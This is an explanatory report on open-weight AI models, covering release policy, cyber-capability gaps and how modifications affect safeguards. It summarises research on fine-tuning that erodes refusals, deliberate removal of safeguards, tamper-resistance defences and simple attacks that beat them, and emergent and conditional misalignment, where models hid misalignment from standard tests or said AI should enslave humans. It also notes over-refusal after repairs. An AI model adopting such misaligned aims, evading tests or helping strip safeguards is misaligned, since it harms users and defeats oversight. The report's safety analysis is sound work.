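The main argument for restricting weights before release is that nobody can undo a release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers the risk of misuse irreversible once the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities are public. Regulators usually have time to learn from early accidents and tighten the rules, but tighter rules would apply only to later models, not to weights already published.

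The two House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Small US carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, despite an official warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect models to be harder to remove because derivatives are harder to find than equipment. They also worry that Chinese developers could raise prices or restrict access once US companies depend on their models. That worry applies less to private copies, because the developer cannot switch them off or start charging for them, at least if they came with an MIT licence.

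As evidence of misuse, the committees cite attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### The case against

Opponents' first argument is about competition. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights with the open-source software that now underlies most of the internet. The copy published by Microsoft (2026) also argues that open weights give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that operators need.

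Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that a mix of open and closed models helps defensive tools spread. Hugging Face's investigation is an example, because the hosted models refused to process the attack data. Restricting weights would also hinder safety research. AISI notes that some of its own research requires access to weights.

Just Security warns that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. The controls would also do little about misuse within the country imposing them. Just Security recommends judging each model separately.

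Other countries have a further reason to oppose restrictions. For up to 18 days in June, foreign customers had no access to two of the most capable hosted models because of a letter from the US government. American customers also lost access, but unlike foreign customers, they could complain to their elected representatives in Congress. A country that keeps open weights on its own machines avoids this risk, while one that relies on future Chinese releases avoids it only partly.

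### How much difference would restriction make?

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, existing open models and hosted services. Both sides can exaggerate when they treat everything a model could do as a consequence of its release. In 2024, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere set out a way to assess marginal risk that includes asking how well existing defences work and how hard it would be to defend against the added threat. The US Commerce Department used the concept the same year when it advised the government to monitor open weights but not to restrict them yet.

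Suppose criminals succeed in 20 attacks a year with the tools they already have, and would succeed in 50 if a new model became public. The marginal risk of releasing the model is 30 attacks a year. If another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later, blocking the first release prevents only 10 attacks, plus any later attacks that defenders learn to stop during those four months.

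This method can miss a gradual increase in risk because every release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If ten releases would each add three attacks a year, a regulator judging each one separately might approve them all, adding 30 attacks a year in total. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed starting date.

The four-month figure is close to a real estimate. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In one of the institute's two kinds of test, models got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for experts with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2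 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier.

The other test used simulated networks. One has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence. The networks also lack active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-guarded company.

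Later results do not show the gap closing steadily. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. The House committees think the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They cite a US developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model from five months earlier. These figures measure different skills, but all fall within four to seven months.

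When the best models improve quickly, a model that is only a short time behind can be much less capable. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged about 76%. In October, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed models.

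Measuring the delay in months also leaves out price and supervision. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek, although each DeepSeek attempt would probably get less far. An attacker who ran an open-weight model on a private cluster would also have no provider to notice the attempts and close the account. An open-weight model can therefore add risk even when a better closed model is already on sale.

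These findings support delaying publication more than banning the weights afterwards. Defenders can spend a few months using the best closed models to find and fix flaws, and a developer that waits before releasing its weights, as Z.AI did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, gives them slightly longer. Once the weights are public, a ban mostly changes the behaviour of operators like the hospital and the bank, which were already unlikely to carry out attacks.

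The US cannot lengthen the gap much by restricting its own developers, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. China could, and its commerce ministry cited AI systems that write malicious software as one reason for the draft controls. In September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. MacCarthy hoped such talks might lead to joint limits on dangerous models, and suggested that the US would have more to bargain with if it required every model on its market, open or closed, to pass the same safety tests.

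## What do modifications do to a model's behaviour and safeguards?

Most people who modify an open-weight model do so for ordinary reasons, such as fitting it onto a smaller machine or teaching it a hospital's vocabulary. Their changes can still weaken the model's refusals, sometimes without them noticing. Other people remove the refusals on purpose.

### How the common modifications work

Full fine-tuning continues the developer's training on new examples, each with a prompt and a desired answer. For each token of the desired answer, the software calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. The penalty is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats the process until it has gone through the dataset once or several times.

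An adapter does the same job with far fewer numbers. As with the bank's five adapters, the base weights W stay fixed:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, has 131,072 entries, or 0.8% as many. The rank limits how varied the changes to W can be, because every row of BA is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of A. The changes can still be large, so a small adapter can change behaviour a great deal.

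Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits and needs no further training. Four bits allow 16 values. If those run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Real formats use a separate scale for each small group of weights, which reduces the rounding error. A model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from 16 GB at 16 bits to about 4 GB at 4 bits, small enough for many laptops.

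A modifier can merge two models derived from the same base by averaging their corresponding weights, so 0.56 in one and 0.48 in the other become 0.52. This takes little time or computing power, but one cannot tell from tests of the two original models how the merged model will behave.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on answers written by another model, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's habits as well as its skills. If the teacher's answers contain few refusals, the student gets little training in refusing.

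### How harmless data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and helpful answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the most harmful score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a slightly smaller effect. Training in larger, less careful steps generally did more damage.

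The penalty described above helps to explain this, because it depends only on the new examples. If none of them contains a harmful request, the training gives no credit for refusing one. Examples in which the model always does as it is told may also push it towards doing so in general. As a simplification, suppose the chance of a refusal depends on the gap s between the model's score for opening with a refusal and its score for opening with an answer:

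chance of refusal = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The same fine-tuning can affect two models very differently, even if both refused nearly everything beforehand. A model with a gap of 3 refuses 95% of the time, and fine-tuning that lowers the gap by 3 reduces this to 50%. A model that starts with a gap of 6 refuses 99.8% of the time, and still refuses 95% of the time after the same reduction.

Researchers disagree about how further training weakens a model's refusals. Some think refusals depend on a small part of the weights' structure, which broad training overwrites, but others have failed to separate that part from the model's general abilities. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless training disrupts a late step in the model's calculation that routes harmful requests to a refusal. If so, the model may keep most of what it learned about harmful requests, which would explain why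 quick repairs often work.

### How large the loss is

Later experiments have found the same effect in newer models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Dolly raised harmfulness substantially, to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5 32B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It comes from Lexsi Labs, a company that licenses its repair software commercially. The researchers trained adapters for four models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged the refusal rates from seven tests. The table shows the change in this average in percentage points.

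| Model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fifteen of the sixteen modified models refused less than before. The subject of the training data does not reliably predict how much refusals fall, since the same kind of training on code left Qwen3 almost unchanged but cut Llama 3.2's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but a fall of 64.5 points is unlikely to be.

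Even training on maths problems can make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Seth and colleagues trained the same model on the same collection and found a fall of only 2.8 points. The two teams probably used different training settings or tests. The choice of test can greatly change the result. After training on medical data, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the harmful requests in one standard test and 22.1% in another.

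All these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the experiments don't show how much a model the size of Kimi K3 would lose. An operator would have to measure that for its own derivative.

General tests can also miss the failures that matter most to a particular operator. In a case study that resembles the bank's lending adapter, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But on prompts that pressed it to break fair-lending rules, it gave justifications based on characteristics such as sex or religion 95.8% of the time, up from 66.7%, and its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. The fair-lending percentages are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts and that refusals may have fallen from just two to none.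 The original model was also a poor choice for lending, since it already gave biased reasons on two-thirds of these prompts.

### When narrow training causes broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

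The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged about 20% of the answers to be misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

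Betley and colleagues ran several controls to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. The flaws alone therefore cannot be the cause. They think the effect depends on the intent that the examples imply, because an assistant that slips flaws into someone's program without being asked seems malicious.

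Another control used models trained to accept harmful requests. They complied with these requests but did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests. An operator that tests only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and they cite later work that found it in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In that work, training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Most of these experiments used data that a language model wrote to be consistently bad, so they are weaker evidence about a hospital that fine-tunes on old records, which are bound to contain some mistakes. One team trained on incorrect answers written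 by people, and the resulting misalignment mostly came with incoherence, which a hospital would be more likely to notice.

There are two main explanations. One is that models learn general patterns of character from their original training text, and that training on insecure code strengthens a pattern that also produces other bad behaviour. Researchers have found evidence for this in a feature of a model's internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona". It grows stronger during such training and then becomes active on unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training erodes the developer's safety training, so older behaviour returns.

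Erosion of safety training cannot fully explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a base model, which has had no safety training to erode, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the finished version did. However, they had to put the questions inside a programming task to get usable answers, which makes it harder to distinguish misalignment from insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts how misaligned its answer to each question will be afterwards. This fits the idea that the training brings out tendencies the model already had.

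Mixing good examples into the training data may hide emergent misalignment rather than prevent it. One team found that the misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training DeepSeek-V3.1 on various mixtures of insecure code and good conversations. The resulting models all looked aligned in standard tests, but they gave misaligned answers when the system prompt concerned coding, and did so more often when the mixture contained more insecure code. A company could therefore approve such a model after general tests and then deploy it as a programming assistant, where the fault would appear.

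Misalignment can also spread through distillation, even if the data looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained a teacher model on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They deleted every sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but a student model trained on the rest could still become misaligned. Reading through distilled data may therefore not be enough to catch the problem.

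### What happens when someone removes the safeguards deliberately

Someone modifying a model can remove its refusals by training it further or by editing its weights directly. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can only make the safeguards harder to remove.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what is left afterwards. They work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. Their measure has two parts. The first is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The questions themselves are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The second is compliance, the share of openly dangerous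 requests that the model answers. Multiplying the two gives

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance,

and the safety gap is the difference in this figure before and after removal.

For the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% at the smallest size to about 85% at the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy. But most of the original models answered under 5% of the dangerous requests, while the modified models answered up to 95%.

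Suppose both the smallest and the largest model went from 4% to 95%. The smallest would rise from 0.02 to 0.52, a gap of 0.50, and the largest from 0.03 to 0.81, a gap of 0.78. The measured gap also grew with model size in both families. With the safeguards intact, the smallest and largest models look almost equally harmless, although the largest knows much more. This is the main argument for tampering evaluations, which test a model after somebody has deliberately modified it.

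The exact figures deserve less weight than the trend. If the questions have four options, a model that knew nothing would get 25% right by guessing, and with 95% compliance it would score 0.24. The measure therefore exaggerates the danger of small models. Multiple-choice questions also can't show whether a model could guide someone through a long practical task. Dombrowski and colleagues add that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones on the same subject, in which case the measure would overstate the risk for models of every size.

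Removing safeguards sometimes makes a model worse at harmless tasks. Scores on trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 points with some methods and hardly changed with others, and the larger models' scores fell less. Developers therefore cannot rely on this damage to deter people from removing safeguards.

### How common are models with reduced safeguards?

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "roleplay". By 9 September 2025 there were 8,608 such repositories, about 0.4% of everything on the site, with 43.1 million recorded downloads in total. For comparison, the ordinary model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million.

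Neither figure is a count of distinct models or users. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format for consumer hardware, and many were repackaged versions of the same model at different levels of quantisation. One person who moves a model between rented machines may download it ten times. The search terms also match role-play models that may have normal safeguards, and they miss modified models whose names don't contain them.

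To check that the labels reflected the models' behaviour, Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe prompts. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The unmodified average would be about 14% without one outlier, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1. It complied with 39% of the prompts although nobody had set out to remove its safeguards. The most compliant model was a merge of other models, one of which was also tested and refused more often, so merging can apparently weaken safeguards further. The sample was small and not random, but the choice of models can't easily explain such a large difference between the modified and unmodified groups.

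Five accounts served 60.6% of recorded downloads, and twenty served 85.8%, so Hugging Face could disrupt the supply by acting against a few accounts, at least until their users uploaded the files again elsewhere. The most common model size was about 8 billion parameters, which needs around 16 GB of memory and fits on a good gaming graphics card. The number of new models per month grew fastest in late 2024, and growth had slowed by the time of the count.

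Nobody has a comparable count of derivatives that lost their safeguards by accident, because their names don't indicate the loss. There are many derivatives overall. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small base models, and warns that organisations may reuse such models without repeating the original safety training.

### Modifications that help

A lower refusal rate can be an improvement, for example when investigators like Hugging Face's have to analyse attack commands. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square killings, and published the retrained model. If safeguards were measured only by counting refusals, this change would look like a loss of safeguards.

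Modification can also make a model usable in a language its developer neglected. Meta's first Llama model handled Chinese badly, partly because its vocabulary had few Chinese characters and it had to build the others from fragments. In 2023, Cui, Yang and Yao added 20,000 Chinese tokens to the vocabulary and trained the model further on Chinese text, which made it considerably better at understanding and writing Chinese.

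The evidence on professional models is mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares medical models with the general models they were built from. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. Overall, medical training had no significant safety benefit. Specialist training can evidently improve safety, but only if the modifier designs it to do so.

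People who modify a model can also partly repair accidental damage to its safeguards. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca data, its rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 500 examples of refusals added to the data, the rate rose only to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better.

Other repairs change the weights after fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its refusal rate on one standard test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then merged some of its layers with those of a version that had extra safety training. The merge took about four seconds and raised the refusal rate to 72.0%. The model's score on medical exam questions also rose, from 50.6% to 53.1%.

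A badly adjusted repair can do more harm than the original training. A different repair, applied to the same model at full strength, cut refusals to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. A repair can also make a model refuse too much, and a high refusal score doesn't rule this out, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. After one repair, the Llama 3.2 model that had lost most of its refusals through code training refused 99.1% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any modification. An operator would need to check that such a model still answers harmless questions that sound alarming, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose.

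Repairing bias has proved harder. In the lending case, a repair to the weights and an adjustment to the model's internal activity while it ran reduced biased justifications from 95.8% to 83.3%. The decision-quality score also improved, but the model still gave biased justifications more often than before the bank-style training.

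## Can developers build in limits that survive later modification?

Repairs help an operator restore its model's refusals, but they don't stop someone who wants to remove them. Developers can only try to make the training needed to remove refusals slow, expensive or short of suitable data. The best results so far come from choosing which texts to train the model on initially.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

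Refusal training hides a model's knowledge but doesn't remove it. If the developer instead filters the relevant texts out of the training data, the model has much less to reveal when somebody strips out its refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and the others on data without texts related to biological weapons, then measured the models' knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on neighbouring subjects.

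Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training data. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 examples, could then be used to classify the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove. This second stage took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train the main model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost about $5,800 at Hyperstack's spot price of $2 per GPU-hour. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, including 8.4% of the documents in the main training data.

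Always choosing the longest answer was enough to get 46% of the original test questions right, so the researchers made two corrected versions before testing the models. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

They then trained the models further on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, in about 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on harmless text did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the main rival method, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. This matters to ordinary operators because their own fine-tuning could otherwise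 bring dangerous knowledge back by accident.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered them well when the summary was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made the models worse at this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defences worked when testers both retrained the model and supplied the text. They point out that a person who can find such a text can also read it, which limits how much the model adds. The model may add more if the text is long and technical, since language models are good at explaining such texts.

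The models in these experiments were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. It is unclear how far the results apply to a model like Kimi K3.

### Why filtering does not always work

Filtering worked much less well for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues report that *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found one form of it ineffective. The reason is hard to identify because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filter used. The filter may have missed too many documents. The larger gpt-oss model also has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and larger models may learn more from whatever a filter misses. A capable model might also work out the missing facts from permitted ones, though *A Safe Path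 to Open Weights* (2026), from the US company Thinking Machines, treats this as an open question.

Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge, but it has not reliably made models resistant to producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because writing toxic text requires no precise facts, whereas laboratory knowledge comes from a small number of documents.

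Hacking skills are difficult to limit because they are also useful for defence and ordinary programming. Developers can also add them in training that happens after filtering. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and all its gains came from later training, yet its score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The card describes the ability as emergent and says it grew faster than Z.AI expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so at least some of the growth was intentional.

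### Training against simulated changes

A developer can also try to make a finished model resist modification. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which starts with a model that already has some safeguard. The software simulates a modifier's fine-tuning, checks how much of the safeguard is left, and adjusts the original weights so that more of it would survive next time. Over many rounds, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

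a × average of S(tamper(θ)) + b × U(θ).

Here tamper(θ) is the model after a simulated change, S is high if the safeguard has failed, and U is high if the original model has become worse at ordinary tasks. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. The second term is essential because a model with random weights would be perfectly resistant but useless.

How long the resistance lasted depended heavily on the choice of S. An obvious option, rewarding the model for making the simulated modifier's errors as large as possible, taught it to obstruct only the first few steps, and the modifier soon recovered. The resistance lasted for the whole simulated run when Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for staying uncertain about the forbidden material.

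The researchers tested the safeguard against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, many of which they had not used in training, and reported that it resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They did not test attempts to bypass it through prompts alone. They also assumed that a modifier would not use a large fraction of the original training compute, since a modifier with that much compute could train its own model.

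Outside researchers found weaknesses in the method. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison, calling it expensive and delicate. They cite two earlier studies, which found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's text less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. One was a December 2024 study of durability by Qi, Wei and colleagues; Qi had also led the Alpaca experiments. Tse and colleagues cite the same study to warn more generally that tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. Even if a safeguard survives 26 attempts to remove it, it may fail against one the testers didn't think of.

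More recent defences have the same problem. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, examined models with recent protections against harmful fine-tuning. Attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time, but simple, well-known methods that involved no fine-tuning raised the rate to between 16% and 96%. The defences' designers had assumed that a modifier needs to teach the model something harmful, but the model had already learned much of it in its original training. "Unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model, has a similar weakness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

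In 2026 the most promising alternative was to train selected capabilities into separate modules that the developer can leave out of the release. Like filtering, this aims to keep the capability out of the published files. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated it only at small scale, so the 2025 filtering experiment still seems to be the strongest published evidence of resistance to retraining.

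### What ten thousand steps cost

Step counts from different tests can't be compared directly, because training steps vary in size. In the filtering experiment, each step covered about 30,000 tokens on average, while a step in another test might cover a few hundred. A model that resists 10,000 steps in one test is therefore not necessarily twenty times as safe as one that resists 500 in another.

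Training steps can also be very cheap. The longest runs in that experiment took about 17 hours on two H200 cards, or 34 GPU-hours. At $4 per GPU-hour, that would cost $136, and doubling the steps would add another $136. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

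They think good data is a bigger obstacle. The harmless biology texts they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. A realistic measure of resistance would therefore include the money, data and expertise needed to modify a model. Even so, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can publish a derivative without safeguards, which people with few resources can download and run.

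### Encrypted weights, locked hardware and split models

A developer could prevent operators from reading the weights instead of making the weights hard to change. It would publish the weights encrypted, and a graphics processor would decrypt them internally with a key the operator never sees. The developer could give the key only to a processor that proves, through remote attestation, that it has loaded approved software. Tse and colleagues describe such schemes as promising in concept but not yet demonstrated at the scale of the largest models.

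Hardware locking ties a model to particular chips, for example by encrypting the weights so that only those chips can decrypt them. If the chips don't have to contact the developer again, the developer can choose who runs the model but cannot revoke that access later. In split deployment, the operator holds some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its own servers, so neither can produce an answer alone.

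| Arrangement | What the operator holds | What the developer can still do | What would end that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | No weights | Monitor use, filter, close accounts | Theft of the weights |
| Split deployment | Some of the layers | Count requests, stop the service, replace its own layers | Somebody training a substitute for the missing layers |
| Encrypted weights, keys on request | All the weights, unreadable | Refuse or withdraw keys, require approved software | One readable copy leaking |
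| Hardware locking without later checks | All the weights, usable on certain chips | Decide at the start which chips can run them | One readable copy leaking |
| Ordinary open weights | All the weights, readable | Publish new versions and warnings | Nothing left to end |

Splitting a model also slows it down. Suppose the two halves exchange 8,192 numbers per token at 2 bytes each. For a document of 10,000 tokens, the operator must send about 164 megabytes, which is manageable. But the model produces one token at a time, and each new token needs a round trip to the developer. If the trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model cannot produce more than 20 tokens a second in a conversation, however fast the chips are. The arrangement also does not keep a discharge letter fully private, because the numbers that leave the hospital can reveal something about the text.

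None of these releases is open-weight in the usual sense, even if anyone can download the files. The public cannot inspect an encrypted model and can modify it only in ways the developer permits. An operator that needs a key from the developer also loses the independence that ordinary open weights provide. A government could stop the developer from issuing keys, through an order like the one that made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026.

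### Releasing in stages

Since no built-in limit is reliable enough for a highly capable model, some developers control the timing of the release instead. Thinking Machines proposes starting with hosted access for a limited group and then widening it to the public, with monitoring. The company would let some users fine-tune the model on its own servers and give vetted safety researchers access to the weights. It would publish the weights last, and only if the evidence supports it. The company has a commercial interest in the fine-tuning stage because it sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker.

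Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test one of its two Inkling models before publishing them. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. In the company's own tests, these versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, so it released both. Comparing a new model with existing ones measures marginal risk, so it can miss a gradual increase in risk across many releases. The company says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

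Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because of the model's hacking ability, while selected security partners tested it. It put the weights online on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

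Z.AI told reporters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use the model.

The delay was probably more useful to defenders. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But the delay lasted only two weeks, and many organisations take longer than that to install a patch. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

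The same article says GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, but that appears to be wrong. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) states that it does not, and IT之家 quotes a Z.AI manager on the actual terms, which require a security review only if an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model to outsiders as a service. This exempts every private operator and all but the largest hosts, so the licence can do little about misuse.

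The model's size may be a bigger obstacle. Its model card lists 753 billion parameters, not the 320 billion that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights and working memory take up about 900 GB, so the model needs a server with eight H200s rather than eight H100s. KIberblick gives a minimum of 217 GB, which would require compressing the weights to little more than 2 bits each.

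### Green, yellow and red

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 turns staged release into a general procedure in which a developer assigns each model to one of three zones. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious modification, the model is in the green zone and the developer can publish its weights. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, and a red one stays unpublished while the developer reassesses it. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, only broader measures are left, such as action by the platforms that distribute it.

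The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced modifier could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The framework gives no formula for combining these factors. It asks the developer for an overall judgement of its own product, but calls for outside audits of models that exceed the best closed ones. Tse and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold than for a hosted model, because the developer can't count on filters or account closures.

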